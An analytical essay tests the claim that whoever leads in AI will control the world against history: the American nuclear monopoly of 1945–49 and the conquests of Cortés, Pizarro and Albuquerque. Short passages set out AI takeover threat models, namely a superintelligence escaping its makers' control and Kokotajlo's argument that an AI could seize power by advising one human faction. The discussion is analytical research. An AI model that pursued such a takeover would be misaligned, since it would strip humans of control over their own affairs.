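# How often technological and economic leads have led to decisive control, and what this implies for AI

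## What counts as a decisive advantage, and what would its base rate measure?

Many people who write about artificial intelligence expect that whoever first builds a sufficiently capable system will gain power over everyone else. They usually have one of two systems in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would surpass humans by a wide margin. The route from such a system to world power has three premises and a conclusion:

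1. AI will transform the economy, and military technology along with it.
2. One actor, a state or a company, will lead in AI.
3. A large lead in a transformative technology gives its holder control over those who lack it.
4. Therefore the leader in AI will be able to control the world.

The premises about AI's effects and about who will lead are forecasts. The premise that large leads give control is a generalisation about history, and we can test it because states have held large technological and economic leads many times and we know roughly what became of them. The argument also has a logical gap, because the conclusion follows only if "control over those who lack it" means control over all of them. If a leading state subdued one neighbour after another until a strong one resisted, the premise would be true on a loose reading, but the conclusion would still be false.

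Published versions of the argument fill in the steps between lead and control. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing as a chain in which AGI automates most or all labour, large groups of AGI systems then speed up economic and technological progress, and the resulting superiority turns into military superiority. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives a longer chain. A small lead widens once one side automates AI research. With a wide enough lead, that side can interfere with its rivals' AI work and build up an economic, then an industrial, and eventually a military advantage. Near the end of both chains, wealth and knowledge become power over other states, and past leads are most relevant to this step.

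### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this view the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives one of its strongest statements in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He writes of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and concludes that the United States must win. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang share much of the premise. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, they compare the power of a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors' power over the Aztecs. Unlike Aschenbrenner, they want states to deter one another from building superintelligence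 by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close.

The idea has also reached politics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

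Skeptics dispute different premises. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes what it calls the "durable lead assumption", arguing that advantages in AI erode quickly. The political scientist James Fearon disputes the inference from a lead to control. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt both that anyone will get far enough ahead and that a modest lead would be enough.

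Others accept most of the argument but deny that a human would end up in charge. Rendall and colleagues warn that if a superintelligence escaped its makers' control, it might take the top position itself. Muskets and steam engines never posed that problem, so the history of technological leads offers little evidence about it.

### What "decisive" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one if its lead in technology and other respects is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

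This standard is so high that a state able to defeat everyone except one great power would not meet it. What it takes to meet the standard also changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. It also distinguishes dominating the world from threatening to destroy it, which may be much easier. A government that could wreck every other country would still face people who refuse its orders, some of them armed. Domination may require that no present or future attack could dislodge the holder.

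In ordinary military usage, "decisive" means much less than it does for Bostrom, since a battle is decisive if it settles a war. Aschenbrenner moves from the ordinary sense to something close to Bostrom's within a few paragraphs. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology. The Iraqi army was the fourth-largest in the world and had had ample time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner then argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, then that the advantage would hold even against an enemy's nuclear deterrent, and finally that a couple of years' lead "would mean complete dominance".

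The Gulf War is not evidence for his claim about nuclear deterrents. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein governed in Baghdad for another twelve years. The claim may still be right, and he has separate arguments for it, for example that sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles.

The critics' usage can be loose too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Bostrom's definition, but their introduction describes a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to "take control over others", which could mean only a few others. Katja Grace (2014) summarised Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*, and one reader offered the Spanish conquests in America as an example of such an advantage, although the Spaniards took two empires, well short of the world. Grace herself included smaller cases in her list of research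 questions, which covered when anyone had gained such an advantage at a smaller scale than the world and what one could learn from it.

Answering her question requires separate names for separate results. A lead may bring any of these four:

| Outcome | What the leader obtains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limited gain | A won war, some territory or a concession; the opponent keeps its government and its independence | The coalition against Iraq, 1991 |
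| Control of one opponent | The power to decide who rules the opponent and what it may do | Spain over the Aztec empire after 1521 |
| Dominance of a region | No state in the region can defy the leader on matters the leader cares about | The United States in Central America and the Caribbean in the early twentieth century |
| Control of the world | The same power over every state, the strongest included | None so far |

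Bostrom's term applies only to the bottom row. Each outcome also needs a duration, since otherwise an occupation that collapses after five years would count the same as a colony that lasts three centuries.

### Having an advantage, using it, and against whom

Bostrom's definition concerns what an actor could do. He uses a separate term, "singleton", for a world that has actually been brought under one authority. Grace summarises a singleton as a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. An actor could hold a decisive advantage and never form a singleton. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* treats the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 as an example, in which the United States had an opportunity to form a world government and did not take it.

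Historians observe what leaders did and have to guess at what they could have done, which affects any count of cases. A leader that took control evidently had the means, at least against that opponent at that time. A leader that did not may have lacked the means, not wanted control, or thought it was not worth the losses. Counting actual takeovers will therefore understate how often leaders had the capability. The success rate among leaders that tried probably overstates it, because governments tend to attack when they expect to win.

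The definition doesn't limit how much a state may lose or risk to achieve domination, so it is awkward to apply to a state that could rule the world only by gambling its own survival. One reader of Grace's post put the odds at 50% and thought that the United States would probably have declined a gamble between global hegemony and destruction. A state facing those odds arguably lacks a decisive strategic advantage, since a 50% chance is hardly "sufficient" for domination. Much of what looks like restraint in the historical record may therefore really be weakness.

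The word "lead" also has two meanings. A technological lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability, which was 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War. Some writers instead count the discoveries that only the leader has. An economic lead is a larger share of world output, or higher output per person, than any rival has. A country can lead on one of these measures but not the other, because a populous country can produce a lot in total while its people remain poor.

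The two leads suggest different routes to control. Aschenbrenner describes a military one. Forethought asks whether a country could instead outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anybody, until it produced more than 99% of global output. Forethought's main reservation is diffusion, the spread of a technology to others through sale, copying, spying, migration or independent discovery.

A decisive advantage also requires that one party hold the lead. Grace notes that AI systems might together become far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if different parties control the copies. The larger the party, the smaller the jump it needs. In a guest contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.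 The United States produces about a quarter of world output, by Forethought's figure, so a threefold rise would be enough for it to match everyone else combined, provided that everyone else stood still.

The strength of the opponent also matters. Iraq in 1991 had a huge army but no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it. The Aztecs had never seen a horse. Neither was a peer rival, meaning a state near the leader in technology, organisation and resources. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about AI using numbered levels of capability. They suggest that a state with AI at level 30 might well dominate competitors at level 15, but it does not follow that any single step up the scale gives dominance over a competitor one level below. Controlling the world includes controlling peer rivals, so victories over isolated opponents, however many, cannot establish that a lead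 would bring world control.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. Forecasters use it as a starting estimate for a new case, then adjust for how that case differs. The past cases they treat as comparable are the reference class.

The base rate can depend heavily on which cases are counted. For example, a historian might list the ten large technological leads that come to mind and find that the leader took control of an opponent in eight of them, a base rate of 80%. If she then searched systematically and found thirty more leads of the same size, none of which ended in control, the rate would fall to 8 in 40, or 20%.

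Next she sorts the forty cases by opponent. In 25, the leader faced a much weaker or isolated opponent, and 7 of these ended in control (28%). In the other 15, it faced a peer rival, and 1 ended in control (about 7%). None of the forty ended in control of the world. She could truthfully report 28%, 20%, 7% or zero from the same forty cases, so a base rate means little unless she states which outcome and which opponents it covers.

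The thirty missing cases are the bigger worry because the omissions are systematic. Leads that built empires are much better documented than leads that lasted only six years before the neighbours copied the machine. Many holders of a lead also never sought control. Christiano observes that a small group with a new technology will usually sell or lease it, since it becomes more useful the more widely people deploy it. Grace gives the example of the invention of writing. A lone inventor might have seen it as a way to seize power alone, but would probably have done better to share it.

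Such leads did not produce control, even where they made their holders rich, but they still belong in the denominator. At the start of a lead, a forecaster does not know whether it will end in conquest, trade or imitation by the neighbours, and anyone forecasting the effects of AI is now in that position. A rate that leaves out the leads that came to little measures only how often memorable leads produce control, and nobody can know at the start which leads will be memorable.

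Analysts have some choice in what to count as a case. Spain conquered both the Aztecs and the Incas, but arguably with a single lead, since the same ships, steel and diseases were behind both conquests. Counting every pair of leader and opponent as a separate case overstates the amount of independent evidence. Analysts must also judge how broad the class of cases should be. A class of all new technologies would contain thousands of cases, including minor ones such as the zip fastener. Only a handful remain if the class is limited to technologies that transformed whole economies, and one disputed case can then change the rate a lot. I know of no rule for choosing the right breadth, so a careful analyst would try several.

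In 2014, Christiano came close to making a base-rate argument about AI. He wrote that new technologies do not typically give small groups a decisive strategic advantage. They spread through the whole world or, in wartime, perhaps stay within a single country or coalition. Anyone who expects AI to give a small group such an advantage therefore has to explain why AI is unusual. That seems the right way to assign the burden of proof, but his generalisation is about small groups, and much of the present worry concerns the United States and China. For states, the relevant part is the wartime exception, which the atomic bomb fits.

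## What did the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 achieve?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States could destroy a city with a single aircraft. It also had by far the largest economy. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a historical study of these years, American output per person was about five times the Soviet level at the start of the period. By 1949 the American advantage in total output had fallen below three to one.

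The American nuclear monopoly is probably the best modern candidate for a lead that could have brought control of the world. It didn't, and Dialogue Review says this is because the United States passed up the opportunity. Whether there was an opportunity depends on how many bombs the Americans had, whether they could deliver them, and what they expected an attack to accomplish.

### The stockpile and the means of delivery

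The official numbers come from the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Older unofficial estimates in both Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* and NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* are consistently higher. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 0.015 megatons.

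| Year | Official count | Official total yield (megatons) | Older estimate (NRDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 640 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 1,005 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 1,436 |

The two counts for 1947 and 1948 differ by more than a factor of two, but this may be mostly because they were taken at different times of year. NRDC counts weapons at the end of each year. The official figures seem to be mid-year counts, since Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) plots them by fiscal year, and fiscal years then ended on 30 June. Each NRDC estimate falls between the official figures for that year and the next, which fits this explanation. On either count, the United States had at most a few dozen bombs until some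 point in 1948.

The American air force had asked for far more bombs. On 15 September 1945, five weeks after Nagasaki, Major General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces sent a study of bomb requirements to Major General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Norstad's staff took the Soviet Union as the likely enemy and listed 66 strategic cities that together made 95% of Soviet aircraft and 97% of Soviet tanks. They calculated that 39 bombs would incapacitate the 15 most important cities and that 204 would destroy all 66. They added 20 bombs to each figure, ten for enemy bases within range of America and ten for cutting off battlefields, for instance by closing the Dardanelles, which brought the totals to 59 and 224. They also assumed that defenders would shoot down 35% of the bombers and that about a quarter of the remaining bombs would miss, so only 48% would be effective. Allowing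 for these losses, they arrived at a minimum of 123 bombs and an ideal stock of 466.

Groves replied (1945, in *Correspondence (“Top Secret”) of the Manhattan Engineer District, 1942-1946*) that Norstad's numbers, a minimum of 123 bombs and an ideal of 466, were excessive. His only objection to the plan was that the staff had underestimated the bombs, each of which he thought would wreck at least twice the area they assumed. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, recalculates the minimum and ideal with one successful bomb per city and gets 73 and 179. The official count of the stockpile for 1948 was below even 73. The stockpile passed Norstad's minimum only in the last year or so of the monopoly, and his ideal after the monopoly had ended.

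The United States would also have struggled to deliver its bombs to Soviet targets. Early bombs weighed around 10,000 pounds, according to *The Early War Plans* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, so only the heaviest bombers could carry them. Until mid-1948 that meant the B-29. Only 30 to 35 B-29s had the necessary modifications, all of them in one group at Roswell, New Mexico, and Battle, in an article on the early Strategic Air Command, counts 22 in 1947. They needed bases abroad because they could not reach Soviet targets from the United States. In 1948 a team of 39 people took nearly two days to assemble a single bomb. All the teams together could prepare two bombs per day, so preparing the 50 in stock would have taken 25 days.

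The crews were poorly prepared. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack, and not one crew hit the target. In 303 runs, half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet from the target. Norstad's staff had assumed that over 75% would land within 3,500 feet. LeMay quickly improved the force, and by January 1949 he had more than 120 atomic-capable aircraft and six assembly teams, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

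Production had stalled as well. Hewlett and Duncan's official history, *Atomic Shield* (1972), describes the Los Alamos laboratory of early 1947 as "but a shell" of the wartime organisation. Most of its well-known scientists had gone home, and known uranium ore seemed barely enough for a modest number of weapons. Few people in Washington knew how bad things were. President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile only in 1947, and a witness quoted in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) remembered him looking "grim and gray". As late as 1949, Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law on atomic energy, complained in a speech that hardly anyone knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

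### What the planners thought an attack would do

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. A committee of six officers, two from each service, studied the question under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon and reported on 12 May 1949. The Harmon Report is the best evidence of what the American military believed its monopoly was worth.

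Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, examined the war plan then in force, code-named TROJAN. It called for atomic attacks on 70 urban areas over about 30 days, followed by further raids with atomic and conventional bombs. They studied the first phase only, and they took for granted that every bomb would reach its target, because a separate study was examining the chances of delivery. Their numbers therefore describe complete success:

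- Up to 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be casualties, out of 28 million living in the target cities.
- Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40% of its capacity. The loss would not be permanent unless further attacks followed. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run critically short.
- Soviet armies could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. They would weaken later, as fuel and equipment ran out.
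- The bombing would not by itself bring about capitulation, "destroy the roots of Communism" or critically weaken the leadership's hold on the people. For most Soviet citizens it would confirm what their government had told them about foreign powers and increase their will to fight.

The Soviet Union had lost roughly 27 million people in the war against Germany without surrendering, which makes the death toll look less decisive. The committee still called the bombs the only means of rapidly inflicting serious damage on the Soviet war effort, and thought the advantages of using them early would be "transcending". It also expected a psychological crisis that the Allies could exploit if armies and propagandists moved quickly.

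The conclusions should be treated with some caution. A draft covering memorandum for the Joint Chiefs accepted them in general but described the psychological ones as informed opinion on a controversial matter. That seems fair, since there was no precedent for an atomic attack on 70 cities in a month. The committee may have underestimated the shock of such an attack. It may also have overestimated the damage, because it assumed perfect delivery only months after LeMay's exercise, in which no crew had hit its target.

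The Americans did not have the armies to exploit a crisis. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* puts the Red Army at about 175 divisions, expandable to 320 within thirty days of mobilisation. A British estimate of March 1949 gave the Western powers ten divisions, plus some brigades, to defend Europe. The National Security Council, which advised the president, thought in November 1948 that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. American planners intended to retreat to Britain and the Suez area, bomb Soviet industry from there, and mobilise a new army to come back. This plan resembled Allied strategy in the Second World War, with better bombs, and would have left the Soviet Union holding most of Europe in the meantime.

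### What the monopoly obtained

Japan surrendered six days after the bombing of Nagasaki, and the United States then occupied the country and rewrote its constitution. In the terms set out earlier, this was control of one opponent. The bomb explains it only in part, because Japan had already lost its navy and most of its empire, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. Historians still dispute which of these factors mattered most. The United States did not go on to gain comparable control over any other opponent.

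In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan at the United Nations to put the world's atomic resources, including the American arsenal, under an international authority. The Soviet Union objected to the plan's inspections, to losing its veto over punishments, and to the Americans giving up their bombs last. The talks deadlocked. Although no other state had a bomb, the United States could not get an agreement that would have stopped its main rival from building one.

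The monopoly also did not loosen the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe, where the Red Army was already in place. In 1947 Moscow kept its satellites out of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for European recovery. Czechoslovakia's Communists took full power in February 1948.

Further afield, Stalin was more careful. In August 1945 he asked for an occupation zone in Japan. Truman refused, and within days the Soviet military forbade its ships and aircraft to go near Hokkaido. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past the agreed withdrawal date of March 1946 but left by May, after Iran took the matter to the United Nations with American support. Later that year Moscow demanded a revision of the treaty on the Turkish Straits, then dropped the demand when Turkey, Britain and the United States refused. Stalin also held back the French and Italian Communist parties until the autumn of 1947.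 These were limited gains for the Americans. The bomb may have contributed to them, but so may Soviet exhaustion after the worst war in the country's history.

The best test of the monopoly was in Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of occupied Germany. The Western powers were preparing to create a West German state, which Soviet leaders regarded as a grave threat. On 24 June 1948 the Soviets cut the last land and water routes from the Western zones to the city. They were about a year from having their own bomb, so waiting would have been safer if the American monopoly had been their main concern.

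The Soviets challenged the United States by blockading West Berlin, but they showed considerable restraint. They left the air corridors open, and Soviet officers kept working with Western ones at the Berlin Air Safety Center to help manage the airlift. They didn't jam the radars, which would have done much to stop the airlift. They let food and coal reach West Berlin from the Soviet zone and made no preparations for a wider war. In 1949, with the airlift succeeding, Stalin lifted the blockade in return for a meeting of foreign ministers. The Western powers kept their access to Berlin and got their West German state.

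*The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this restraint partly to fear of the bomb, and some of Stalin's private remarks support that reading. After Hiroshima he told his scientists that the balance had been broken and that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us". But according to the study, there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when making their decisions about Berlin.

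During the Berlin blockade, Truman sent B-29s to Europe. Many observers took this as a nuclear signal, but the aircraft had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. Dingman (1988), in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*, found that American statesmen doubted at the time whether the bombers had done much to settle the crisis. They became more confident in the gesture later, as they forgot the details. The nuclear monopoly did not prevent the blockade, but it may have helped keep it from becoming a war. That would still be far less than control over what the Soviet Union did in its own half of Europe.

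### How long did the Americans think they had?

Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied widely. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, warned that any nation with good technical resources could catch up in three or four years. Restricted Data reports that Groves thought the Soviet Union would need 20 years. He was counting on a uranium shortage and had a low opinion of Soviet industry. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought that mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. It repeated those dates on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. By then an American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the explosion, and Truman announced the news on 23 September.

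The actual lag was four years and six weeks. Bush and Conant were nearly right, the CIA's best guess was almost four years too late, and Groves was wrong by a factor of five. Groves knew as well as anyone how hard the work had been, so the people who knew the most about it did not necessarily make the best forecasts.

Spying partly explains how quickly the Soviet Union built a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was a close copy. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that without this help the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. By his estimate, perfect American security would have prolonged the monopoly by two or three years. The Soviets still had to obtain uranium and build reactors themselves, which took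 most of the effort.

The Soviet Union put few resources into its atomic project during the war against Germany, and Stalin ordered a crash programme only after the fighting ended. A poorer, half-ruined state therefore needed roughly four years to copy the most advanced weapon in the world once it made this a priority. Holloway estimates that it would have taken six or seven years without spies.

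### The case for attacking first

Some people reasoned that the United States should use its monopoly before it ended. Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in several articles and speeches that the Western powers should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to accept international control of atomic energy. He thought the Soviets would probably give way. If they didn't, he preferred a war soon to a later one in which both sides had bombs.

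Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly power's capacity to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. John von Neumann, the mathematician who had helped design the plutonium bomb, favoured attacking the Soviet Union without delay. According to a 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, he asked people who proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow why they should not do it today.

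Officials publicly made the case for preventive war in the summer of 1950. The Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later Major General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could break up the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson.

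Truman objected on moral grounds to starting a war. He said in a broadcast that September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. But he was willing to use the bomb in some circumstances. In September 1948 he had approved a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons in a war, and he told his defence secretary that he prayed never to have to make the decision to use them again but would make it if necessary.

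Preventive war also faced a military objection. NSC-68, the strategy review Truman received in April 1950, rejected it partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. The review also predicted that an atomic attack alone would not make the Kremlin capitulate and that Soviet forces could still seize most or all of Eurasia. Harmon's committee had reached very similar conclusions a year earlier. Russell's proposal largely avoided this objection, since he hoped that the threat of war would be enough. But such a threat is not very frightening if the other side knows that the country making it expects the war to go badly. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* judges that Soviet spies almost certainly gave Stalin the general outline of the American war plans.

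### Unable or unwilling?

Either the United States lacked a decisive strategic advantage during its nuclear monopoly, or it had one and declined to use it.

For 1945 to 1948 the first reading is clearly better. A state with 13 bombs, about 30 suitable aircraft and almost nobody to assemble the weapons could have done terrible damage to a few cities, but it could not have conquered the Soviet Union, and the Red Army would have been free to take Western Europe in reply. By the summer of 1949 the Americans had 170 bombs or more and a better air force. They could probably have devastated much of urban Russia while losing much of Europe for a time. American officers still did not expect a surrender, and an occupation would have needed a very large army, which the United States had sent home. Bostrom's standard also requires control of the whole world, of which the Soviet Union was only the most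 difficult part.

The second reading is stronger than the stockpile figures suggest, because American weakness was partly a choice. The government let Los Alamos run down. It built 7 bombs in the official count for 1946 and 4 in 1947, then 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995) dates the decision to create a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, and tight budgets slowed the build-up even then. A government set on world domination in August 1945 would have kept the scientists, the bombers and the army, and had a much larger arsenal by 1948.

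It is hard to say how much larger the stockpile could have been. Ore was scarce, one of the plutonium reactors was having problems, and some of the later growth came from designs, tested in the spring of 1948, that used scarce material more efficiently. Soldiers and voters also wanted the troops brought home. So the United States may have declined to build a decisive advantage, but it did not have one ready to use. Dialogue Review's argument requires that it had one and left it unused.

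The American monopoly should count as a lead that did not produce control of a peer rival or of the world, but not as a failed attempt, because no president attempted to gain such control. We can learn little from it about what a more aggressive government would have achieved with the same head start, except that such a government would have had to begin preparing before the lead looked decisive.

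### Did the chance come later, in 1950–53?

American nuclear superiority outlasted the monopoly, which ended in August 1949. Dingman recounts that when the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to carry them. The Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way flights or by smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships. Later unofficial estimates put the Soviet stockpile at about 5 weapons in 1950 and 120 in 1953. The American stockpile grew from 299 to 1,169 over the same years. The United States also tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

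If the United States could ever have destroyed the Soviet Union as a functioning state, it was probably towards the end of this period. By 1952 the stockpile was well above the 466 bombs that Norstad's staff had wanted, and jet bombers and overseas bases were making delivery easier. At the start, the old limits still applied. When the fighting in Korea began, no aircraft equipped for nuclear weapons was outside the continental United States, and Strategic Air Command thought it would need three months to bomb Moscow into submission.

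The second reading is therefore somewhat more plausible after 1949, because American leaders had a much stronger nuclear position and repeatedly discussed using it. On the first evening of the Korean crisis, Truman asked whether the Air Force could knock out Soviet bases near Korea. The Air Force chief said it could if it used atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans in case the Soviet Union joined the war. In July 1950 the Joint Chiefs put aside a suggestion to give General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Far East, atomic weapons, partly because they doubted the bombs would be decisive there. Four months later China, which had no nuclear weapons, sent its army against American troops and drove them back.

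President Eisenhower considered nuclear weapons usable when he took office in January 1953. In May, Vice President Richard Nixon made a limited version of the preventive argument, suggesting that it might be better to take drastic action before Soviet nuclear strength grew. Eisenhower rejected the argument, saying that Washington desperately needed its European allies. He also worried, as Truman had, that the Soviet Union would retaliate against Japan.

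The Korean War ended in July 1953 with an armistice line close to where it had begun. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, later claimed that a nuclear warning to China had brought the settlement. Dingman found much milder language in the records. When Dulles spoke to India's prime minister that May, expecting him to pass the message to Beijing, he said only that the United States would probably make a stronger military effort if the talks failed, and that this might extend the area of conflict.

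Soviet cities had thus become far more vulnerable by 1953, but America's allies were no safer, and a war would have begun on their territory. That May, Eisenhower's National Security Council considered a limited plan to expand the Korean War with nuclear strikes on China. Even that plan required a year of preparations, which Eisenhower did not order to begin.

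## How did small European expeditions gain control of large states?

The United States could not control its main rival even when it had the world's largest economy and the only atomic bombs. Some sixteenth-century Europeans made much larger gains with far fewer resources. A few hundred Spaniards began the conquest of the two largest empires in the Americas, and a small Portuguese force seized several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues from these cases that an AI could take over the world without overwhelming power.

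Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, says he is not a historian. He took his figures from Wikipedia, and sixteenth-century numbers are rough in any case. According to HistoryNet, the Spanish conquistadors wrote self-serving accounts that exaggerate and contradict one another.

### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way inland Cortés fought the Tlaxcalans, an independent people surrounded by Aztec territory, and then allied with them. The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, received him in the capital. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for several months.

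Cortés's expedition was illegal, and in 1520 the governor of Cuba sent about 900 Spaniards to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast with fewer than 300 of his own men, surprised the newcomers and took most of them into his army. While he was away, the Spaniards he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city's people rose against them. Moctezuma died in the revolt, and the Spaniards fought their way out that summer with heavy losses.

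They recovered in Tlaxcala, then returned in May 1521 and besieged the city for eleven weeks. By then, according to Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The outcome was in doubt for some time. On 30 June the defenders wounded Cortés and captured dozens of Spaniards, whom they later killed. The city fell on 13 August.

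Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had swept through it, and the emperor, Atahualpa, had just beaten his brother in a war over the succession. Pizarro said he came in peace, but at their first meeting he ambushed Atahualpa's retinue and took him prisoner. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him. With the help of local allies, he took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a revolt that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and they did not defeat the last Inca resistance until 1572.

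Afonso de Albuquerque aimed instead to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and shut other traders out, a plan he helped the Portuguese king make in 1506. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and some local allies. He took Goa in India in 1510, Malacca on the Malay Peninsula in 1511 and Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf in 1515. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, whose capture would have closed the Red Sea to his competitors, although Kokotajlo says that he had completed the plan by that year.

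| | Mexico, 1519–21 | Peru, 1532–72 | Indian Ocean, 1510–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans | About 500 at the landing, 1,000 at the final siege | 168 at first, with reinforcements later | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 at the siege | Inca generals and their followers; numbers uncertain | Smaller contingents |
| Opponents | 80,000–300,000 warriors | The armies of a larger empire | City garrisons, about 20,000 men at Malacca by the usual account |
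| Level of outcome | Control of one opponent | Control of one opponent, secure only after 40 years | Control of a few port cities; a limited gain against the large states |
| Duration | 300 years | Until the 1820s | Hormuz to 1622, Malacca to 1641, Goa to 1961 |

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was answering a view he had met among researchers, including Grace and Christiano. On that view, an AI that begins in a laboratory has almost no resources, so it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. Christiano's estimate that a small team would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity follows the same logic. Kokotajlo thinks this misdescribes how conquest works, and he argues in four steps:

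1. The conquistadors had a tiny share of the resources in play. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, and no national army stood behind him.
2. Their technology was better, but not by an overwhelming margin. Their opponents could kill them and often did. Some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannons than he had.
3. Technology therefore can't be the whole explanation. If Cortés had equipped and trained 500 local warriors and then left, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. His guess is that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests.
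4. An AI with advantages of similar size might do the same. It could, for instance, advise one human faction in a conflict and end up as the real ruler when that faction won.

He claims only that such a takeover is "occasionally possible", which is much weaker than saying that a lead usually brings control.

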